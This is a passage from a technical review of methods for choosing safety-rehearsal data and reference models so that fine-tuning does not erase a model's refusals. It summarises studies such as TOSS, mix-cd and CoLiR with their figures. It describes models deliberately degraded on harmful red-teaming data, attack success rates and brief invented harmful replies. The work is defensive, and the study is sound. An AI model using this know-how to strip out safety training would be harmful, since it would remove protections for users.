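The implicit reward is also sensitive to wording. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared it with an explicit reward model, which computes a score from the network's internal representation of the whole response. They trained both kinds to rank four responses that agreed with a statement above four that disagreed, and both learned to do so perfectly. The explicit models also ranked paraphrases of the same responses perfectly, but the implicit models were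 right only about 2% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

This happens because tokens compete for probability at each position. Training that makes "I" a more likely first word of a refusal can make "Sorry" less likely, even though both can begin good refusals. A pool drawn from several public datasets contains many styles of refusal, and this score may be higher for the aligned model's own style than for equally safe alternatives. Eight training responses are an extreme test, and real preference data cover far more wordings. But when Razin and colleagues trained on a large general preference dataset, the explicit models were still more reliable on paraphrased and translated responses, while the implicit ones did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

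### Safety-degraded against benign

The comparison in the third row of the table has the opposite aim. The developer deliberately tunes one model on harmful responses (the safety-degraded model) and another on harmless ones (the benign model), then looks for text that the safety-degraded model predicts better. Each reply's score is its loss per token under the benign model minus its loss per token under the safety-degraded model. In an invented example, a reply that starts to help someone slip an insect into another person's food has a loss of 2.2 under the benign model and 1.0 under the safety-degraded model, so it scores 1.2. A refusal has losses of 1.5 and 2.5, respectively, and scores −1.0. A cake recipe has a loss of 1.1 under both and scores 0.

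This is useful for discarding examples from either the candidate pool or the task data, and TOSS, a filtering method covered in the next section, relies on it. It is less useful for deciding what to keep. A very low score means that a response is unlike harmful compliance, which is true of every firm refusal, whether or not the model needs practice at it.

### Aligned against fine-tuned

The last pairing gives the *forgetting score*, the rise in an example's loss from the aligned model to the fine-tuned model. It is close to the ideal pairing derived in the previous section, which also used the fine-tuned model as the background. This pairing requires a trial run, in which the developer fine-tunes once without rehearsal and scores the pool. The developer then starts again from the aligned model with the chosen examples mixed in.

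### Typical examples and protective examples

The pairings disagree because being typical of safe behaviour and being worth rehearsing are different properties. A typical example looks like the safety data, while an example is worth rehearsing if training on it keeps the model safe on other prompts. Suppose the pool contains two examples. One is a stock refusal ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") of a request for a bomb recipe. The other is a borderline case, such as a careful answer to a question about medicine doses that could come from a worried parent or from someone planning an overdose. The losses per token are invented, and the aligned model serves as the safety-tuned one.

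| | Stock refusal | Borderline case |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, background model | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Loss, aligned model | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Loss after fine-tuning | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Score against the background (typicality) | **1.5** | 0.5 |
| Forgetting score | 0 | **0.7** |

Comparing the aligned model with the background ranks the stock refusal first by a wide margin, but fine-tuning did not change that refusal, so a rehearsal slot used on it is probably wasted. The forgetting score ranks the borderline case first.

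A little algebra connects the two scores:

forgetting = − (background loss − fine-tuned loss)

The first bracket is the typicality score, or how much the example gained from safety training. The second is how much of that gain remains. The stock refusal gained 1.5 and kept all of it. The borderline case gained only 0.5 and then lost 0.7, ending 0.2 below where it started.

If fine-tuning wiped out the same fraction of every gain, the two rankings would be identical and the developer could use the simpler score without a trial run. With a uniform loss of 40%, for example, the stock refusal would lose 0.6 and the borderline case 0.2. Something like this might happen if fine-tuned models simply drift back towards their pre-training behaviour, which is one proposed explanation for the damage. If fine-tuning instead removes a much larger fraction of the gain for some kinds of request than for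 others, typicality is a poor guide.

The forgetting score isn't a direct measure of protection either, because it only measures how the likelihood of one piece of text changed. A model fine-tuned on terse medical answers will probably assign lower probability to long, apologetic refusals, even if it still refuses everything it should. Those refusals would then get high forgetting scores because of their style. A forgotten example may also be so peculiar that relearning it doesn't improve the model's responses to other prompts. The only sure test of protection is to rehearse the examples and measure the model's behaviour on new prompts.

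### Difficult is not the same as forgotten

Zeng, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment*, give a reason to be careful about dropping the second model and rehearsing whatever has a high loss under the current one. They fine-tuned an instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on selections from a pool of about 300,000 chat, mathematics, code and safety examples. Each selection method could keep 10% of the tokens.

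| Selector | Task score | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.9 | 81.2% | 9.6% |
| Highest current loss | 70.8 | 76.9% | 11.3% |
| Highest judged quality | 71.6 | 85.1% | 14.4% |
| Most diverse | 69.4 | 82.3% | 10.4% |

Selecting by loss gave a better task score than random selection but made the model worse at both kinds of refusal, even though the high-loss selection contained refusal phrases 1.25 times as often as the pool did. Zeng and colleagues suggest that a loss-based selector picks examples the model predicts poorly, such as ambiguous safety cases and refusals in unusual formats. Some of these will have been hard for the aligned model too. The forgetting score subtracts the aligned model's loss, which removes the part of the difficulty that existed before fine-tuning.

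The selectors in this experiment chose the whole training set, so it gives little evidence about how much a small rehearsal set would matter. It does show that two selectors can produce models with nearly the same task score but quite different refusal behavior.

The best evidence in favour of borderline cases comes from preference training. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) starts with pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. It computes each response's implicit reward from an aligned Llama-3 model and its checkpoint before preference training, then keeps the tenth of the pairs with the smallest gap between the two rewards. A small gap means the rewards barely distinguish the better response from the worse one. It also means a larger training signal, because the loss weights each pair by σ(−β · gap), where σ is the logistic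 function. The weight is 0.5 at a gap of zero and shrinks as the gap grows.

A separate model was then trained on the selected pairs to judge responses. On the safety questions of RewardBench, a test of such judges, it beat a judge trained on a random tenth of the data by 2.5 to 6.6 percentage points across four datasets. It also beat a judge trained on all the data every time. So near-ties can be quite useful for safety training, at least when the model being trained is a judge.

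Applying this result to rehearsal raises two problems. The first is that a near-tie describes a pair of responses, which may both have high implicit rewards or both have low ones, so the result doesn't support picking single responses with a low ratio. The second is label errors. Qi, Xu and Jin rank by the signed gap, so the top pairs are those where the rejected response scores higher than the chosen one. Some of these are valuable hard cases, but others are mislabelled. Public safety data contain enough bad responses to make that a real worry.

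In research on safety rehearsal itself, the test in which Zhang and colleagues gave every prompt the same refusal supports using hard cases rather than stock ones. But *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) attributes the effectiveness of safety examples to refusal behaviour and variety across harm categories, so a set made up entirely of borderline cases, where the right response is often a partial answer, could be a mistake.

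### Rehearsing collateral damage

In *An Efficient Rehearsal Scheme for Catastrophic Forgetting Mitigation during Multi-stage Fine-tuning*, Bai, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) tested rehearsing what the model is forgetting, though on ordinary language tasks rather than safety. They call an old example *collateral damage* if the model got it right before fine-tuning and gets it wrong afterwards. Where there is no right or wrong answer, they count an example as damaged if its loss was below a threshold τ before fine-tuning and is above τ afterwards. They set τ so that 90% of the old examples start out below it.

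This is stricter than requiring a high forgetting score. With τ at 1.2, the borderline case above counts as damaged, because its loss went from 0.9 to 1.6. A response whose loss went from 3.0 to 4.0 has a higher forgetting score (1.0) but doesn't count, since the aligned model was never likely to produce it. In a safety pool, that condition would screen out many bad responses, such as the one about the insect. It might also screen out the prompts that Zhang and colleagues found most protective. The model was failing those prompts before any fine-tuning, so a good refusal of one can easily have a high loss from the start.

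The obvious way to find damaged examples is to run the current model over all the old data, again and again as training proceeds. Bai and colleagues avoid this with a method called mix-cd, which estimates damage by group:

1. Divide the old data into bins, for example by label and by the original model's loss.
2. Begin by rehearsing a random sample. Training has to compute the model's predictions on these examples anyway, so checking them costs nothing extra.
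3. Compare those predictions with stored ones from the original model. For each bin k, count the examples rehearsed so far, nₖ, and the damaged ones among them, uₖ.
4. In the next round, draw examples from each bin in proportion to its size times its estimated damage rate, uₖ/nₖ. Then update the counts and repeat.

For safety data, the bins could be harm categories. Suppose the bins are the same size, and 40 of 100 rehearsed cybercrime examples turn out to be damaged, compared with 10 of 100 self-harm examples. The next round would then draw four cybercrime examples for every self-harm example. Examples within each bin are still chosen at random.

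The estimates are obviously biased, because they come from examples the model has just been trained on. Bai and colleagues checked this by estimating the rates from held-out examples instead, and the results were about the same.

They tested mix-cd on three kinds of fine-tuning. One model judged whether one sentence follows from another, and was fine-tuned to do so on scientific text instead of general text. Another answered general questions and was fine-tuned on biomedical ones. The third translated 50 languages into English and learned to translate Danish. For each method, they varied the share of computation spent on rehearsal and plotted performance on the old task against performance on the new one. In all three settings, mix-cd gave a better trade-off than random rehearsal for the same total computation. It drew at least twice as many damaged examples as random sampling.

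One of the more direct methods in the comparison computed the rise in loss for each candidate, which is exactly the forgetting score, and rehearsed the top half. When scoring counted against the same compute budget as training, this method did no better than random rehearsal. The compute used for scoring explains much of that result. Bai and colleagues treat a forward pass as a third of the compute needed to train on an example. Scoring two candidates to keep one therefore uses two thirds of the compute for a training example, so a fixed budget covers only 60% as many rehearsed examples. The penalty would be much smaller for safety rehearsal, where a developer might score the pool once after a trial run and the rehearsal set is a small part of the training data. The result is therefore stronger evidence against constant rescoring than against the forgetting score itself.

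The methods that performed worst chose their examples before fine-tuning began. Bai and colleagues attribute the poor results to a lack of information about the new task. Any score that compares the aligned model with a fixed background also lacks this information, although the methods that did worst here ranked examples by variety or by the model's uncertainty, not by a likelihood ratio.

Damage was also uneven across bins, which mix-cd requires to beat random sampling. This is evidence against the convenient case where fine-tuning removes the same fraction of every gain. But the models were small by current standards, and each round of training used at least 1,000 examples of the new task. A safety rehearsal set of 100 examples across 20 harm categories would have only five per category, far too few to estimate a damage rate.

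### Replaying the largest gains

If a trial run is too expensive, one can instead rehearse the data on which the model improved most during earlier training, since it may have the most to lose there. *Policy Improvement-Guided Replay for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a likelihood ratio to select this data. Its method, Contrastive Likelihood Replay (CoLiR), preserves task skills during reinforcement learning. It has not been tested on safety behaviour and does not use supervised fine-tuning.

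The models learn five tasks in sequence, including medical image questions, navigation and visual puzzles. For each prompt, the model generates eight answers and an automatic checker marks them right or wrong. After each task, CoLiR stores up to 80 prompts and mixes them into the training for later tasks. It doesn't store the answers, so the model writes new ones and the checker marks those too.

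The score for a prompt compares the model after learning the task, π_T, with the model before, π₀. It has two parts:

P₁ = average of log [π_T(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] over correct answers from the later model

P₂ = average of log [π₀(y | x) / π_T(y | x)] over incorrect answers from the earlier model

S = (P₁ + P₂) / 2

P₁ is the usual likelihood ratio of a trained model to its starting point, computed on good answers. P₂ measures how much training has suppressed bad answers. In a safety version, P₁ would be computed on refusals by the aligned model, and P₂ on harmful answers by the model before safety training.

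Three propositions link the score to real improvement. One assumes that training reaches the exact optimum of a reward with a penalty for moving away from π₀, as in the theory of preference training above. P₁ is then higher for prompts that the earlier model failed more often, just as the log-ratio was 0.84 for the rarely refused request and 0.07 for the other. But Luo and colleagues train with GSPO, which doesn't need that penalty, and they apply one only to replayed prompts. Under the next proposition, which doesn't make this assumption, P₁ equals the log of the ratio of new to old success rates, plus a term for how much the mix of correct answers has changed. This proposition requires both success rates to be strictly between 0 and 1, and both models to be able to produce the same correct answers.

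The last one covers the full score:

2S = logit p_T − logit p₀ + ε

Here p₀ and p_T are the success rates before and after, and logit p is the log-odds, log [p / (1 − p)]. The term ε is never negative and measures how much the wording has shifted within the correct answers and within the incorrect ones. A prompt whose success rate rose from 20% to 80% gains 2.77 in log-odds, so S is at least 1.39. But a prompt with no improvement can reach the same score if ε is 2.77. A high score guarantees improvement only if ε is known to be small, and CoLiR ranks prompts without estimating ε. This could be a serious weakness for safety, because alignment training changes a model's style as well as its decisions.

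The experiments used three sizes of Qwen3-VL, an open-weight model that takes images and text. The figures are mean accuracy over the five tasks at the end of the sequence.

| Model size | GSPO without replay | Best other method | CoLiR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 44.10% | 52.96% | 55.32% |
| 4 billion | 56.57% | 61.59% | 69.35% |
| 8 billion | 50.79% | 59.08% | 68.17% |

These large gains come mostly from a single task. In the 8-billion-parameter model, navigation accuracy was 3.15% without replay and 94.81% with CoLiR. Over the other four tasks, CoLiR averaged 61.5%, slightly below the 62.7% for GSPO alone.

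A comparison of selection rules on the 4-billion-parameter model separates the benefit of selecting data by score from the benefit of replaying any data at all, which the table above also doesn't do.

| How to choose the prompts | Final mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full score, P₁ and P₂ | 69.35% |
| P₁ alone | 66.80% |
| Random | 66.59% |
| P₂ alone | 64.00% |
| Largest gain in measured accuracy | 63.08% |

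Random replay accounts for about ten of the thirteen points that CoLiR adds to GSPO. Selecting examples by the full score adds less than three more. Selecting by P₁ alone, the closest option here to ranking safety examples by the aligned-to-base ratio, does about as well as random choice. Selecting by P₂ alone or by the gain in accuracy does worse than random.

A simple filter contributed more to accuracy than the score did. CoLiR considers only prompts that the earlier model sometimes got wrong and that the later model still gets right on some attempts and wrong on others. Without this filter, final accuracy fell to 60.78%, even with the full score.

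Another test casts doubt on the ranking. Luo and colleagues took a single checkpoint after the navigation task and trained three copies on mathematics, one replaying the 80 highest-scoring navigation prompts, one the 80 lowest-scoring and one 80 random ones. Navigation accuracy was 91.28%, 86.83% and 84.60% respectively. The highest-scoring prompts worked best, but the lowest-scoring ones worked better than the random ones, which shouldn't happen if prompts with higher scores are always more useful to replay. Luo and colleagues suggest that low-scoring prompts are often ones the model gets right about half the time, which gives reinforcement learning a strong signal. The result may also be due to chance. All three copies replayed the same medical prompts, yet their medical accuracy ranged from 64.86% to 69.27%, so differences of four or five points may have little to do with which prompts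 the score selected.

For safety rehearsal, CoLiR offers some support for comparing good responses with bad ones and for filtering before ranking, but almost none for ranking by the trained-to-untrained likelihood ratio of good responses alone.

### The reverse problem

Reference models can also help protect general skills from safety training. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) look for the preference pairs that most harm skills such as mathematics and coding. Their method, BALIGN, compares two responses under one reference model, whereas the likelihood-ratio score compares one response under two models. The *reference margin* is the log-likelihood per token of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. BALIGN avoids pairs with a large positive or negative margin, because the model either favours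 the preferred response already and has little to learn, or favours the rejected one so strongly that training has to reverse that preference.

To test the margin by itself, Kim, Lian and colleagues used it to sort a set of preference data into five equal groups by risk, then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each. The model's general ability fell by 0.08 points with the smallest-margin group and by 3.48 points with the largest-margin group, which also taught it less about human preferences. The full method also measures differences in length and vocabulary overlap with general-skills data. When the same model was trained on the 5% of the harmlessness data that this method selected, its general ability fell by 0.93 points, compared with 5.42 for the full dataset. A random 5% lowered it by only 1.08 points, so most of the improvement came from training on less data. The selection made more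 difference to what the model learned, where preference accuracy rose by 10.82 points, compared with 7.00 for the random sample.

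## How good the reference models must be

A likelihood ratio is only as informative as the difference between its two models. A developer usually makes one by tuning a copy of an existing model on a few hundred or a few thousand examples, and wants both to be small enough to score a large pool with little compute. The closest safety evidence on how well such models work comes from *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a method called TOSS. TOSS compares the losses of two tuned models, but it removes parts of the task data instead of choosing rehearsal examples.

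### How TOSS works

Li and colleagues take an aligned model and tune two copies of it. The safety-degraded model learns from harmful requests with harmful answers, and the utility-oriented model learns from good examples of the task. Each response token yⱼ in the task data then gets the score

S(yⱼ) = log p_H(yⱼ | x, y₁…yⱼ₋₁) − log p_U(yⱼ | x, y₁…yⱼ₋₁)

where x is the prompt, H is the safety-degraded model and U is the utility-oriented one. Suppose an answer to a burglary question opens with "Sure", and this token has a probability of 0.40 under H and 0.05 under U. Its score is log 8, or about 2.1. A token that both models predict equally well scores 0, and one that is ten times as probable under U scores −2.3.

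TOSS ranks all the response tokens in the dataset together and masks the top 10%. The masked tokens stay in the text as context but don't count towards the loss.

Both reference models use LoRA and make two passes through their data. The safety-degraded model trains on roughly a tenth of the red-teaming conversations in Anthropic's HH-RLHF collection, in which people tried to get harmful answers out of a model. The sample covers only some kinds of harm, such as crime, violence and abuse. The utility-oriented model trains on about 3% of OpenOrca, a large set of general instructions, at a tenth of the safety-degraded model's learning rate.

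The main experiment fine-tunes two aligned models on REDORCA, which combines 90,000 ordinary instruction pairs from SlimOrca with 22,000 harmful pairs from Anthropic's red-teaming data. GPT-4o compares each model's replies with those of a model trained on all of REDORCA. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won, so 50 means no improvement. Anthropic HH and HEx-PHI are safety tests, and the SlimOrca rows measure performance on held-out tasks.

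| Model | Test | No selection | Random tokens removed | SafeInstr | DSIR | SEAL | TOSS | TOSS-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Anthropic HH | 50 | 52.50 | 51.49 | 67.38 | 58.20 | 88.82 | 88.85 |
| Llama-3-8B | HEx-PHI | 50 | 65.03 | 64.63 | 60.83 | 68.83 | 87.54 | 93.79 |
| Llama-3-8B | SlimOrca | 50 | 47.97 | 50.47 | 53.81 | 57.41 | 68.37 | 68.85 |
| Llama-3-8B | Average | 50 | 55.16 | 55.53 | 60.67 | 61.48 | 81.57 | 83.83 |
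| Llama-2-7B | Anthropic HH | 50 | 48.00 | 48.16 | 63.70 | 58.57 | 83.22 | 86.98 |
| Llama-2-7B | HEx-PHI | 50 | 49.16 | 51.34 | 56.99 | 50.33 | 69.90 | 74.43 |
| Llama-2-7B | SlimOrca | 50 | 52.74 | 53.10 | 52.03 | 52.51 | 57.29 | 60.73 |
| Llama-2-7B | Average | 50 | 49.96 | 50.86 | 57.57 | 53.80 | 70.13 | 74.04 |

SafeInstr is ordinary safety rehearsal, using the kind of data that Bianchi and colleagues introduced. It did no better here than removing tokens at random, probably because "a few" safe examples can't outweigh 22,000 harmful ones. DSIR and SEAL both discard a tenth of the examples. SEAL takes much more compute because it trains a ranker to decide which examples to drop. DSIR only counts words and word pairs, but it scored nearly as high as SEAL on Llama-3 (60.67 against 61.48) and higher on Llama-2 (57.57 against 53.80).

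Another measure contradicts this result, which would otherwise be encouraging for scores that take little compute. Li and colleagues also had a language model rate the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5. On both safety tests and for both models, the replies after DSIR selection were rated slightly more harmful on average than those after no selection. The DSIR models used refusal phrases more often, so they may have refused more requests while giving worse answers to the rest.

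TOSS did better than no selection on every measure, though the models it produced were still far from safe. On HEx-PHI, the Llama-3 attack success rate was 86.96% without selection, 54.54% with TOSS and 43.63% with TOSS-Pro. Any reply without a standard refusal phrase counted as a successful attack, so these rates may be too high. The harmfulness rating fell from 4.18 without selection to 2.72 with TOSS and 2.09 with TOSS-Pro.

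### Why the test is favourable

The harmful examples used to train the safety-degraded model and those hidden in the task data both come from Anthropic's red-teaming collections. One of the safety tests also comes from Anthropic's data. The utility-oriented model has a similar overlap, because SlimOrca is a cleaned-up subset of OpenOrca. TOSS therefore had the advantage of searching for text very similar to its reference models' training data.

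Li and colleagues tested a less familiar kind of harm by leaving privacy violations out of the safety-degraded model's training and adding privacy examples from a different dataset to the task data. TOSS still won 90.80% of the HEx-PHI comparisons. But they report results only for whole benchmarks, so good performance on other harms could hide a failure on privacy. Most of the harmful task data also came from the familiar source.

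The 10% limit also favours TOSS. REDORCA has 112,000 examples, so a method that discards a tenth of them can remove at most 11,200 of the 22,000 harmful pairs. TOSS can mask parts of all 22,000, and it masks a much larger share of the harmful responses than of the ordinary ones. The limit only partly explains TOSS's advantage, because TOSS also beat SEAL at every other discard ratio that Li and colleagues tried.

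TOSS kept its lead when the mix of data changed. When 30%, 50% or 70% of the data was harmful, it won between 69% and 70% of the HEx-PHI comparisons. With mathematics problems in place of SlimOrca, it won 93.18%, and accuracy on grade-school mathematics was 62.97%, up from 58.59% without selection.

TOSS's results were much weaker on a dataset with no explicitly harmful content, which is the most relevant test for a developer with harmless task data. Li and colleagues built this dataset using SlimOrca and some benign examples that earlier work had found to damage safety. TOSS won only 57.55% of the comparisons on Anthropic's test and 55.75% on HEx-PHI, where SEAL won 55.57%. Most of the large gains in the main table therefore seem to come from finding harmful text, which is easier than finding harmless text that weakens refusals.

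### What each reference model contributes

Li and colleagues also ran TOSS with each reference model alone. With only the safety-degraded model, the fine-tuned model was safer but much worse at the task, because TOSS masked tokens that the task needed. With only the utility-oriented model, task performance improved but safety did not. This fits Moore and Lewis's finding that a single likelihood does not distinguish what is characteristic of the target from what is predictable anyway.

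Scoring whole examples by their average token score worked substantially worse than scoring tokens individually. This matters for rehearsal, which normally uses whole responses. Whole-example scoring may again have done worse partly because it can discard only a limited number of harmful examples. But averaging also hides strong signals in a few tokens, as with the long refusal whose score fell from 0.85 to 0.034 per token. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning shifts the model towards the safety-degraded one most strongly in the first few tokens of a response. Masking the first five tokens of every response made the model somewhat safer but hurt its task performance, and some later tokens had shifted too.

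TOSS-Pro improves the safety-degraded model before the final scoring. It finds the task examples that contain the highest-scoring tokens, adds them to the harmful training set, tunes the safety-degraded model on the enlarged set and repeats the process. One round raised the HEx-PHI win rate for Llama-3 from 87.54% to 91.13%, and a second raised it to 93.79%. Adding randomly chosen task examples gave only 87.37%, so the choice of examples matters. However, training the safety-degraded model on task data could let a hostile user influence it.

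Applying the same refinement to the utility-oriented model did not help. After two rounds, the HEx-PHI win rate was 84.63% and the task win rate was 67.42%, both slightly lower than with plain TOSS. The harmful model was apparently the weaker of the two, so a developer with limited time should focus on refining the model that represents the rarer behaviour.

### Small scorers for larger models

Brandfonbrener and colleagues give the best evidence that a pair of small reference models can choose data for a larger model. They used two 150-million-parameter models to select web text for a model with 1.2 billion parameters. With books as the target, the larger model matched one trained on 25 billion randomly selected tokens while using 25 times less data. With eight multiple-choice benchmarks as the target, it needed 11 times less data. These experiments trained models from scratch on ordinary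 text, so they don't directly test safety rehearsal.

The scorers can also be weaker than the model they help to train. In a test where every model had 150 million parameters, Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained a model on the selected text and then fine-tuned it on the target books. Its loss on new books was 3.258, compared with 3.441 for the target model used to select the text. The scorers were only used to rank the text, which is easier than predicting it well.

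Small models can do this partly because the score subtracts one loss from another. If a small model predicts the name of a rare chemical poorly, the name will have a high loss under both the target and the background version, and the two losses will largely cancel, leaving the effect of the target data. But a small model may also fail to detect that a request disguised as a short story is asking for a poison recipe. Both versions will then give a careful refusal a high loss, as they would any odd reply to a story, and the score will miss an example that may be worth rehearsing.

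Other selection methods give similar results, although none of the following tests uses a likelihood ratio to choose safety examples. In *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025), models with as few as 125 million parameters selected training text for a 760-million-parameter model. The selected text beat random selection at every scorer size, and the benefit began to shrink only when training the scorer took a quarter of the larger model's compute. In *BLISS* (2025), a 31-million-parameter model was sufficient to select pre-training data for a 410-million-parameter one. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on subsets of instruction data found in a search with a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The subsets' rankings at the two sizes had a correlation of 0.82, which is high enough to tell strong subsets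 from weak ones but not to pick the best.

Larger scorers have some advantage. *When Less is More* (2023) ranked pre-training text by its perplexity under a single reference model and tried reference models from 124 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest gave a final model with 2.2% lower perplexity than the best result from the smallest. That is a small gain for a scorer about 400 times as large, and a single-model score lacks the benefit of subtracting a second model's score.

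Using scorers from a different model family seems riskier than using small ones. *SPICE* (2026), another method for selecting fine-tuning data, used Qwen and Llama models of about the same size to choose examples for Qwen2-7B, and the Llama model's choices worked noticeably worse. But when scorers with 0.5 or 7 billion parameters chose data for models of more than 70 billion in the same family, training on these subsets matched or beat training on all the data. Similarly, *Pick the Mixture, Not the Samples* (2026) used a selection made with Qwen to train Llama-3.2-3B, and this selection did no better than stratified sampling (a difference of −0.030, p = 0.45). Recalculating the value of each example with Llama, while keeping the same mixture of sources, changed the difference to +0.091 (p = 0.0067). *ProDS* (2025), however, used Llama models to select data for Llama, Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek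 models, and the results were only slightly better when the architectures matched.

The TOSS experiments include one transfer test in the opposite direction, from a larger scorer to smaller models. Li and colleagues reused the data they had masked for Llama-3-8B to train two smaller models with the same tokenizer. The average win rate was 63.9% for the 1-billion-parameter model and 68.07% for the 3-billion one. Both are lower than the 81.57% for Llama-3-8B but higher than the rates for DSIR, the best of the other methods (59.91% and 55.20%). Li and colleagues didn't train reference models at the smaller sizes, so it's unclear how much of the drop comes from the transfer.

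For safety rehearsal, a pair of small reference models from the same family as the aligned model is therefore a sensible first choice, but they must still be capable enough to recognise a harmful request.

### Errors from a small target set

A small target set may leave out some kinds of safe behaviour, and the target model may memorise the examples it does contain. Suppose safe behaviour covers 20 equally common kinds of request. A random target set of 20 examples has a 36% chance of missing any given kind (0.95²⁰), so it will miss about seven of the 20 on average. With 100 examples, the chance falls to 0.6%, and the set will usually include all 20. If the target set contains no refusals of self-harm requests, the target model may still score them well because they resemble other refusals, but this isn't guaranteed.

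A small target set also makes the importance weights hard to estimate. A higher-capacity model usually has more estimation error for the same amount of data, so Grangier and Iter suggest a smaller scorer as one way to limit overfitting. This reason for preferring a small scorer applies even when compute is plentiful.

Li and colleagues trained the safety-degraded model for Llama-2 on fewer harmful examples and measured the effect on TOSS. The figures are win rates on HEx-PHI and SlimOrca.

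| Harmful training examples | TOSS, safety | TOSS, task | TOSS-Pro, safety | TOSS-Pro, task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,300 | 69 | 57.29 | 74.43 | 60.73 |
| 1,000 | 55.96 | 53.47 | 74.11 | 56.80 |
| 500 | 43.81 | 50.12 | 73.87 | 59.45 |

Losing 300 examples removed about two thirds of the safety gain. With 500 examples, selection made the model less safe than no selection, so a poor reference model can do harm. Two rounds of refinement repaired almost all the damage, but only because the task data contained thousands more harmful examples for TOSS-Pro to learn from. A developer choosing refusals from a pool could try something similar by adding the highest-scoring refusals to the target set, but any mistakes among them would then lead to more mistakes of the same kind.

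Two methods that don't tune a model on the target set need far fewer examples. *TRIM* (2025) scores texts using a model's attention patterns. With grade-school mathematics as the target, final accuracy was 27.37% with five target examples, 30.25% with 20 and 30.18% with 100. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) compares which neurons respond to each text. The top fifth of the pool selected with 200 target examples overlapped by 94% with the top fifth selected with 10,000. Both tests target a single, fairly uniform benchmark, and a few examples can represent grade-school mathematics much better than they can represent every kind of harmful request.

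In *Train on Validation (ToV)*, Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2025) come closest to testing the likelihood ratio itself on instruction data. They trained Llama-3-8B on 4,096 random examples from a pool of 36,864 to get a background model, then trained a copy of it for one pass on 1,024 target examples at a tenth of the learning rate. They scored each remaining example by the change in its log-likelihood per token between the two models, averaged over four rounds of this procedure. They filled half of the final training set with top-scoring examples and half at random. With 8,192 examples in total, this gave a lower loss on new target data than random selection in all five experiments, and a lower loss than LESS, a gradient-based method that takes more compute, in four of them.

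So about a thousand target examples can be enough for a useful ratio. But the targets were general instruction datasets such as Alpaca and SlimOrca, and a lower loss on a dataset does not necessarily mean safer behaviour. A safety developer will also probably have far less data than the 7.4 million target tokens that Brandfonbrener and colleagues used in their benchmark experiment. For example, a set of 500 refusals with 100 tokens each contains only 50,000 tokens.

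### Mislabelled target data

A target set for safety can contain unsafe responses, as many public datasets do. Suppose half the responses in the pool are good refusals and half are harmful compliance. A clean target set contains only refusals, so the ideal importance weights are 2 for a refusal and 0 for compliance. If a tenth of the target set is compliance, the weights become 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If two fifths is compliance, they become 1.2 and 0.8.

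Refusals still rank first in each case, but the gap in log-likelihood ratio shrinks from log 9 ≈ 2.2 to log 1.5 ≈ 0.4. A gap of 0.4 is small enough for differences in length or style to reverse many rankings. Errors that cluster are worse than errors spread evenly. If most of the target responses about poisons are unsafe, unsafe responses on that topic will score higher than safe ones, even if the rest of the set is safe.

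*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tested how wrong labels affect a related task, removing unwanted knowledge from pre-training data. The best classifier had an error rate of 11%. Flipping a random share r of its labels raises the error rate to 0.11 + 0.78r, or 18.8% when r is 0.1. Filtering became substantially worse as more labels were flipped. Classifiers generalised well from poor labels when they worked on single tokens, but not when they worked on whole documents. This is another reason to look at scores for individual tokens before averaging them.

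Wrong content also appears to matter more than untidy writing. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compared several kinds of error in training data. Wrong labels in 40% of the examples did the most damage, while typos usually improved accuracy slightly. In *When Less is More*, a reference model trained on Wikipedia gave better results in most settings than one trained on raw web text. A developer preparing a target set should therefore spend the time checking whether each response is safe, and can read a few hundred responses by hand.

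### Matching tokenizers and starting points

Both reference models should use the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, because otherwise their losses per token aren't comparable. Suppose the target model splits a refusal into 10 tokens with an average loss of 2.0, and the background model splits it into 15 tokens with an average loss of 1.6. The background model looks better per token, but its total loss is 24, compared with 20 for the target model. If the tokenizers have to differ, one can compare total losses or losses per character. TOSS can't do this, because it compares the two models on the same token.

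If selection picks only whole examples, the final model can use a different tokenizer from the reference models, because it can re-tokenize the chosen text. Token masks are harder to transfer between tokenizers, which is why Li and colleagues tested transfer only between models with the same one. If the reference models were trained with different markers around the user's message, part of the score will reflect that difference in format.

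Starting points matter for a similar reason. If the target model began as some model A, the score splits into two parts:

log p_T − log p_B = [log p_T − log p_A] + [log p_A − log p_B]

The first bracket is the effect of training on the target set. The second is the difference that already existed between the starting model and the background model, such as a preference for longer answers or a better knowledge of chemistry. The second bracket disappears only when A and B are the same model. TOSS tunes both of its reference models from the same aligned model, so they don't differ because of unrelated earlier training.

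Jain and colleagues tested a milder mismatch. In their main method, the target model starts each round as a fresh copy of the background model. In a variant, the two models start from the same weights but then train separately, so they differ more with each round. The main method worked somewhat better. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found a larger effect when they adapted RHO-LOSS to their eight benchmarks. With a target model trained from scratch on the small target set, average accuracy was 46.1%, about the same as the 46.3% for random selection. Average accuracy rose to 48.5% when the target model started from a model already trained on general text.

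But a shared starting point doesn't guarantee a useful difference. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also tried selecting web text to improve prediction of the same kind of web text. Their background and target models were two checkpoints from one training run, after 2.5 and 3.1 billion tokens. The selected data were no better than a random sample. Selection could also do no better than random if the candidate pool contains only good refusals much like the target set.

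### Reference models that go stale

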